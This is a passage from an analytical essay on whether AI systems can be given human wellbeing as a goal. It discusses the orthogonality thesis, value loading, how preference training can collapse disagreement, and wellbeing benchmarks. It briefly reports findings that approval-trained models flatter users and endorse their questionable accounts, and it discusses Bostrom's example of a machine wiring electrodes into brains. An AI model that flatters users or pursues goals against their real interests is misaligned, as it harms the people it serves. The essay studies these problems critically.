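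Armstrong asked why philosophical ability should have this effect if mathematical ability wouldn't. The commenter answered that working out how to make decisions and working out what to aim for both seem to involve a dislike of arbitrariness. Another participant replied that an agent with a definite goal wouldn't achieve more of it by making its goals less arbitrary. Nobody in the discussion could rule the suggestion out, and the commenter's main complaint was that Armstrong had called such convergence very unlikely. But the most able philosophers we know of haven't converged on one account of wellbeing. Even if the suggestion is correct, it concerns skill in philosophy, so it doesn't support the inference from skill in psychology.

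### Whether some goals are harder to carry

Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, thought Yudkowsky was far too confident in giving the thesis a probability of 99 per cent. In the comments on the Arbital article, he wrote that when he imagined the thesis failing, it seemed much more likely to fail for "human values" than for "paperclips". Human values cover more than one teacher's wellbeing, but his reasons could apply to wellbeing too.

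A large system may be unable to do most of its work with all-purpose parts and consult its goal only at the end. If the goal has to shape what the parts do, a more complex goal means slightly more work. The system's designers could shorten the goal by making it indirect, as in "I want whatever is written in the envelope over there", but even that might be longer than the simplest possible goal. Christiano also suggested that systems whose only goal is to spread their own influence might have an advantage, because they needn't spend effort keeping their internal processes directed at some other aim.

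He didn't think the loss would be a disaster. He imagined two competing projects whose productivity varies randomly by about a factor of two. If one project is 5 per cent less productive, its chance of winning falls from 50 per cent to about 48. Combining this with his other views, he estimated the overall loss at tenths of a percentage point.

This is all speculative, as Christiano said himself, but if he is right, an agent that pursued wellbeing would be a little less able than one that pursued paperclips. That loss would come from the complexity of the goal, so it doesn't rescue the argument based on philosophers' disagreement. If every philosopher accepted the same long objective list, the goal would be just as complicated. And a crude hedonist goal might be nearly as simple as one about paperclips, even though philosophers disagree about hedonism. A deferential goal resembles the envelope,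 except that we don't know whether there is anything inside.

Armstrong excludes from the thesis any goal that would take five planets' worth of material to describe, or that an agent would need five years to check each time it consulted it. An agent with such a goal couldn't function on any reasonable timescale. The remaining thesis is that highly intelligent agents could have more or less any goal of feasible complexity, as long as the goal doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence.

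This exclusion doesn't cover wellbeing. People have argued about wellbeing for more than two thousand years, but a definition of it can still be short. "The balance of pleasant over unpleasant feeling" takes one line, although an agent would need a great deal of psychology to apply it. If the word is left undefined, there is no description that could be too complex.

The exclusion comes closest to applying to a deferential goal, such as "whatever wellbeing turns out to be." This goal is short, but an agent that had to settle what wellbeing is before each decision would never help the teacher. It could avoid this by acting on its current credences, like the system that chose life C, while continuing to look for a better answer. It could also prefer options that do well on every account of wellbeing, such as curing her insomnia.

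### If "paperclip" is vague too

The contrast between happiness and paperclips assumes that everyone knows what a paperclip is. Petersen denied this. Beyond staples and microscopic clips, he asked whether a clip counts if it exists only in a simulated world, or if nobody could ever use it because the machine has turned all the paper and all the people into more clips. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, a machine that maximises paperclips is much less dangerous.

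The goal of making paperclips also has borderline cases. Carlsmith reports Yudkowsky's view that we couldn't build a paperclip maximiser because it would search so hard that it reached borderline objects, which it would classify differently from us. Telling it to ask us wouldn't help, because "ask" and "us" have borderline cases too. Carlsmith replies that a concept only has to hold up under as much searching as an actual system does. This reply is more reassuring about paperclips than about wellbeing, because the disputed paperclips are mostly exotic objects, while people disagree about wellbeing in cases as ordinary as someone who is happy because they believe a lie about their marriage.

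Petersen's examples show that it is wrong to call "paperclip" precise and "wellbeing" vague. The two problems still differ, because people can decide by decree what counts as a paperclip but not what is good for the teacher.

His claim that there is no sharp line between specifying an end and finding means is a bigger threat, because the distinction between the two obstacles relies on separating U from P. Petersen suggests that an agent may really be learning a single function from actions to scores, and that how we divide it into beliefs and values may be largely arbitrary. Option X shows what he has in mind. It scored 65 because the system gave lives A and B equal chances and scores of 80 and 50. A different system could give A a chance of only 25 per cent and a score of 110, and would also arrive at 65:

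0.25 × 110 + 0.75 × 50 = 65

Both systems would choose X over an option worth 60, so that choice doesn't reveal which beliefs and values each one has. But suppose both learn that the teacher is trusting, so that X will certainly lead to life A, and are then offered another life that each scores at 90. The system that scores A at 80 will take the offer, and the one that scores it at 110 will refuse. The division between P and U can therefore affect what an agent chooses once it learns something new, at least if the agent scores a life the same way however that life came about. The division may still be blurred in real agents, as it may be in Scrooge's change of heart, but it isn't always arbitrary.

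Petersen also asks how any agent could learn a final goal. If the agent changes its goal by some standard, that standard seems to have been its real goal all along. If it has no standard, the change is arbitrary and the agent has learned nothing. He calls this Hume's dilemma, after the philosopher David Hume. He answers that an agent can make a vague goal more specific by looking for the version that fits best with everything else it believes and wants. He thinks this coherence is a standard, but too formal to be a goal itself.

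Petersen discusses a design that averages over many candidate versions of U, weighting each by the probability that it is the right one. The choice among lives A, B and C is a small example. He admits that it is a mystery how to specify what makes a candidate right, or how the agent should update the probabilities. The credences of one third in the example face the same problem. Coherence doesn't obviously solve it, since a hedonist and a desire theorist can each have a coherent view. Petersen concedes that coherence may not be enough for ethics either, citing the philosopher Allan Gibbard's example of a thoroughly coherent Caligula who wants as much suffering as possible.

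Petersen hopes that an agent that had to learn a complex goal would also take account of what its designers, and eventually everyone else, wanted. He gives about a 30 per cent chance that superintelligent machines would automatically be ethical. He is right that an agent with a deferential goal has to work out what to aim for as part of its task, so being bad at philosophy makes it less competent. But he makes an exception for goals that people specify precisely in advance, such as making paperclips of a given alloy, shape and size. A machine with an equally exact definition of pleasant feeling could keep getting better at psychology without ever having a reason to ask whether pleasant feeling was the right goal.

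## Whether a model that has learned the word "happiness" has a settled goal

If an agent's goal is an undefined word, someone has to say what the word means. In 2014 this looked like a coding problem, because Bostrom's programmer had no term for happiness to build on. A developer today can start from a language model that already uses "happiness" about as competently as most people do. But the model still may not know what she means if she tells it to make people happy.

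### An argument about Bostrom's example

In Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, a machine with the goal "make us happy" puts electrodes into the pleasure centres of our brains. Bostrom imagines a reader objecting that such a clever machine must understand that nobody meant this. He answers that it may well understand, but its final goal is to make us happy, not to do what the programmers meant.

In late 2025 several people who follow AI closely debated online whether language models have made this answer out of date. One writer argued that they have. Bostrom's programmer must state the goal before the machine understands anything, so the goal is a crude definition in code. The machine comes to understand happiness well only later, when it is too powerful for anyone to correct. Developers now work in the opposite order. They first train a model on text, which gives it a detailed representation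 of happiness, and then train it to behave in particular ways, so they could use that representation to state the goal. The writer thought the problem had once seemed impossible even in principle but was now merely tricky. They didn't expect the approach to work automatically, and thought that naively training a system against a language model's judgements would end badly.

Critics replied that Bostrom never said the machine would fail to understand happiness. He called the difficulty "value loading", and a machine can represent happiness very well without aiming at it. They also doubted that developers could use the representation, because researchers can find activity inside a model that correlates with some behaviour but can't yet extract a whole concept and make it another system's goal. One critic suspected that the concept of human values in current models would give bad results if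 a system optimised hard for it.

The critics are right about what Bostrom wrote, and the first writer is right that the order of training matters. But to refute Bostrom, someone would have to show that training a model that understands our values early also makes it care about them. Both sides mostly wrote as if happiness had one correct representation, and disagreed about when a machine would have it and whether anyone could use it.

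### Understanding a word and having a goal

The argument can run together three claims:

- The model understands the word "happiness".
- The model pursues what the word refers to.
- The word refers to one definite thing.

There is good reason to accept the claim about understanding, at least for ordinary purposes. *Are Today's LLMs Ready to Explain Well-Being Concepts?* (2025) examines 43,880 explanations that language models wrote of 2,194 concepts related to wellbeing, or 20 for each concept. A good explanation of "wellbeing" itself should mention that people don't agree on a definition, as this study does in its introduction. So a model that understands the word very well has a reason to doubt that it refers to one definite thing. (Understanding the word also doesn't supply facts about particular people, as Pataranutaporn and colleagues showed with their predictions of life satisfaction.)

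Whether a model pursues happiness depends on its training. Developers commonly show people two responses, ask which they prefer, and train the model to produce more like it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this rewards whatever pleases the user by the end of the turn. They cite findings that models endorse users' questionable accounts of a situation far more often than people do, and that users readily take a model's personal advice but are no better off for it. A model trained this way could explain why flattery is bad for people and still flatter them.

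Prinzing makes a similar separation in *Friendly superintelligent AI*. He uses "concept learning puzzles" for both the task of saying precisely what happiness is and the task of turning that analysis into a program. He then assumes that both are solved and asks which goal to give the machine. He thinks this question is still hard because of cases like the electrodes, which would make us feel happy but wouldn't give us what he considers a life well lived.

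That comment shows that the two stages are harder to separate than he suggests. If "happiness" means pleasant feeling, the machine with the electrodes has done what we asked, and Prinzing's complaint is that we asked for the wrong thing. But if "happiness" means a life that goes well, the machine has learned the wrong concept, so the concept learning puzzles weren't solved.

Prinzing himself proposes telling the machine to love humanity. He cites psychological research in which people found it contradictory to say that someone loves a person but isn't invested in her wellbeing for her own sake. A loving machine would therefore try to benefit us, and it would better understand what love involves as it became more intelligent. It wouldn't always give people what they want, just as someone who loves Bea might not give her the house by the sea she longs for if he thinks it would be bad for her.

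But two people can love Bea equally and disagree about what is good for her. Prinzing concedes in a footnote that the machine needs sensible views about what wellbeing is, since a religious zealot might sincerely believe that she helps people by forcibly converting them. He expects a superintelligent machine to have better-informed views than ours. This makes "love humanity" at least partly a deferential goal. Prinzing thinks the zealot would probably change her mind if she stopped believing in an afterlife, so she is an easier case than Ruth and Daniel, who have no such belief to correct.

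### Learning a concept from people who disagree

A language model learns "happiness" from text by people like Ruth and Daniel, at first by learning to predict how the text continues. Suppose that 70 per cent of the passages about deceived husbands go on to say that the husband was worse off, and 30 per cent say he wasn't. The standard training error is lowest when the model gives these continuations probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. With more context, it can improve its predictions by favouring "no worse off" after a page of Bentham and "worse off" after a page of Nozick. In neither case has it determined who is right. *Can Machines Philosophize?* (2025) says that language models' outputs reflect the distribution of views in their training text.

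Training on people's preferences can then hide the disagreement. Suppose each answer has a reward r, and a number β sets how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier habits. In a standard version of the method, the ideal result is

odds after training = odds before training × e^((r_1 − r_2) ÷ β)

Suppose 70 per cent of the people comparing answers prefer "worse off". A common way of converting preferences into rewards makes r_1 − r_2 equal to the natural logarithm of 0.7 ÷ 0.3, or about 0.85. If β is 0.25, the odds of the model answering "worse off" rise from 7:3 to about 69:1. It then produces that answer about 99 per cent of the time, although three in ten of the people disagree with it. Anyone who asked the question repeatedly would think the model had a settled view, and in a sense it does, but nobody chose that view by comparing the arguments.

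Developers could instead reward the model for describing the debate fairly. That would suit a philosophy student, but if the same model manages the husband's post, it still has to either pass on the letter from his wife's lover or hold it back.

### What would show that a model favours one account

The best test cases are ones like the deceived husband, where people still disagree after the fixed-facts test. Researchers should look at the advice a model gives as well as asking whether it accepts hedonism, because it can repeat a common opinion about hedonism and then advise differently. They should also vary the wording, the language and the person supposedly asking. If the model's verdict on the husband changes with the user's name, it has no stable account of happiness.

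*The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a way to check whether a model's choices are consistent, though for moral questions in general. Each model received 161 prompts, and each prompt offered 100 combinations of answers. Within a prompt, a higher answer to one question meant a lower answer to another, and the size of this trade-off varied from prompt to prompt. The researchers could then test whether the choices fit one set of preferences or were circular, with A preferred to B, B to C, and C to A.

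Researchers could adapt this to wellbeing by offering a model pairs of lives, one with more true beliefs and the other with more pleasure, and varying the difference in pleasure. A hedonist would never give up pleasure for truth as such. An objective list theorist who counts truth as a good would give up a little pleasure for it, but might refuse to give up a lot. A desire theorist's choices would depend on what the person in the story wanted, so they should change when the story says that she would rather not know. All three would choose consistently, so consistency alone wouldn't tell these accounts apart, but the amount of pleasure given up for truth in each story would.

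*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (2026) comes close to such a test. The researchers showed pairs of life stories to OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and to a broadly representative sample of Americans, and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. The model also valued several features of the lives about as much as people did.

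This is good evidence that the model has learned what people tend to prefer, but it doesn't show which account of wellbeing the model favours. The study covers features such as income, longevity and working conditions, and someone could prefer a longer life whichever account they accept. People may also prefer a life for reasons other than their own wellbeing, such as the good it lets them do.

A model also does not need to understand anyone in particular to predict a person's preferences better than another person would. Suppose 70 per cent of people prefer the first life in some pair. Two people picked at random will agree 58 per cent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58), while a model that ignores the minority and always picks the more popular life will agree with a random person 70 per cent of the time.

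### How current work chooses a target

In *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, a report led by Google DeepMind, Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues (2024) described three kinds of theories of wellbeing (hedonism, desire theories and objective lists) and objections to each, but did not choose between them. They asked developers to be open about their assumptions, because any measure of wellbeing relies on some idea of what wellbeing is. They also warned that aiming to satisfy desires could be dangerous in practice. An assistant may see only what users choose in the moment, not what they would want on reflection, so it could satisfy their short-term wishes at the expense of their lives as a whole.

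*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a project directed by the company Gloo. The benchmark has 1,229 questions about seven areas of life: character, relationships, happiness, meaning, health, finances and faith. Some questions have a correct answer, and others ask for free-text advice on a realistic situation. Other language models, each instructed to act as an expert in one area, grade the advice. They also grade it on areas the question wasn't about, so a reply about debt can lose marks for what it implies about character. Of the 28 models tested, the best scored 72 out of 100.

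The benchmark combines the seven scores by multiplying them and taking the seventh root, which gives their geometric mean. A model that gets 80 in six areas and 20 in the seventh has an ordinary average of 71.4 but a geometric mean of about 65.6, so it can't fully make up for bad advice about relationships with good advice about money. The score measures the quality of single answers, as other language models judge them. It doesn't show whether anyone who followed the advice was better off a year later.

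The seven areas form an objective list, and choosing them required judgement. Most come from the epidemiologist Tyler VanderWeele, who looked for things that nearly everyone wants and that people seek for their own sake. Financial stability isn't sought for its own sake, but he included it because it helps people keep the rest. He regarded religious community as a route to flourishing, not as one of its main parts. Hilliard and colleagues added faith as a separate area, partly because communion with God is central to what many religious people mean by flourishing.

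In *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Through a Christian Understanding of Human Flourishing*, Skytland, Parsons and colleagues (2026) graded 20 models on the same 807 questions by a benchmark's general criteria and by Christian ones, combining the scores in the same way. Scores were about 17 points lower under the Christian criteria, and 31 points lower for faith. They conclude that models default to a secular outlook centred on individual autonomy and subjective wellbeing. They may be right, but models would probably also lose points if the judges were strict hedonists or Buddhists, because developers train them to be acceptable to almost everybody. It is safer to conclude that a model can't be scored on whether it supports flourishing until somebody specifies whose idea of flourishing to use.

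*Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier et al., 2026) calls for AI systems that actively support flourishing without imposing one idea of the good life. It proposes systems that can represent several conceptions of the good and reason about the trade-offs between them, while users and communities decide which aims a system should pursue. Some values, such as safety and close relationships, recur across many cultures, though the paper acknowledges that even these are not universal.

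This is a reasonable way to divide authority, but it isn't neutral between accounts of wellbeing. Laukkonen and colleagues want a system to help people, with their consent, act on their higher-order goals rather than on every impulse. A global desire theorist could take that as a description of wellbeing itself. A hedonist would accept it only if people who live by their higher-order goals feel better. Laukkonen and colleagues could reply that they are defending people's right to run their own lives, whatever wellbeing turns out to be. They concede that designers can't avoid a normative choice when values are fundamentally opposed.

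### Whether a compromise is enough

Anderson and colleagues give a practical defence of leaving the dispute open. They want companies to offer at least one optional mode trained and evaluated for long-term wellbeing, which they say requires no commitment to a single philosophical doctrine. The user would choose whether the model acts as a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks along with her or a coach that challenges her. The model would have to justify any disagreement, and she could overrule it.

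Many of the examples support the defence. A parent who refuses a child's every request for sweets and a smoker who worries about his health both face a conflict between now and later, and all three accounts could support the same advice. The difficulty in these cases is factual, because someone has to find out what happens to people weeks after a conversation, and that takes much more work than asking whether they liked the reply. A system that did this could improve greatly on one that aims at approval, even if nobody had settled what wellbeing is.

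The defence is weaker when the outcomes conflict. Anderson and colleagues suggest measuring outcomes such as reduced regret, progress towards goals, better relationships and more accurate beliefs. Suppose a model can either comfort the teacher about her marriage or tell her the truth. Comfort scores 80 for her mood and 40 for the accuracy of her beliefs, and the truth scores 55 and 60. Comfort has the higher ordinary average, 60 to 57.5, but the truth has the higher geometric mean, about 57.4 to 56.6. If someone decides that the accuracy scale should start lower and adds 20 points to both accuracy scores, comfort has the higher geometric mean too. None of these changes involves a new fact about her, so the rule for combining scores is part of an account of wellbeing, whether or not its designer thinks of it that way.

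Letting the user decide would avoid some of these conflicts. The teacher could tell her assistant in advance that she prefers candour to comfort, and most people could state such a preference about their health or their writing. Her preference is harder to find out if she has never thought about it and the assistant, which sorts the family's email, has already seen what her husband writes to his friends. If she asks whether he still loves her, asking whether she wants an honest answer would give her a good idea of what the answer is.
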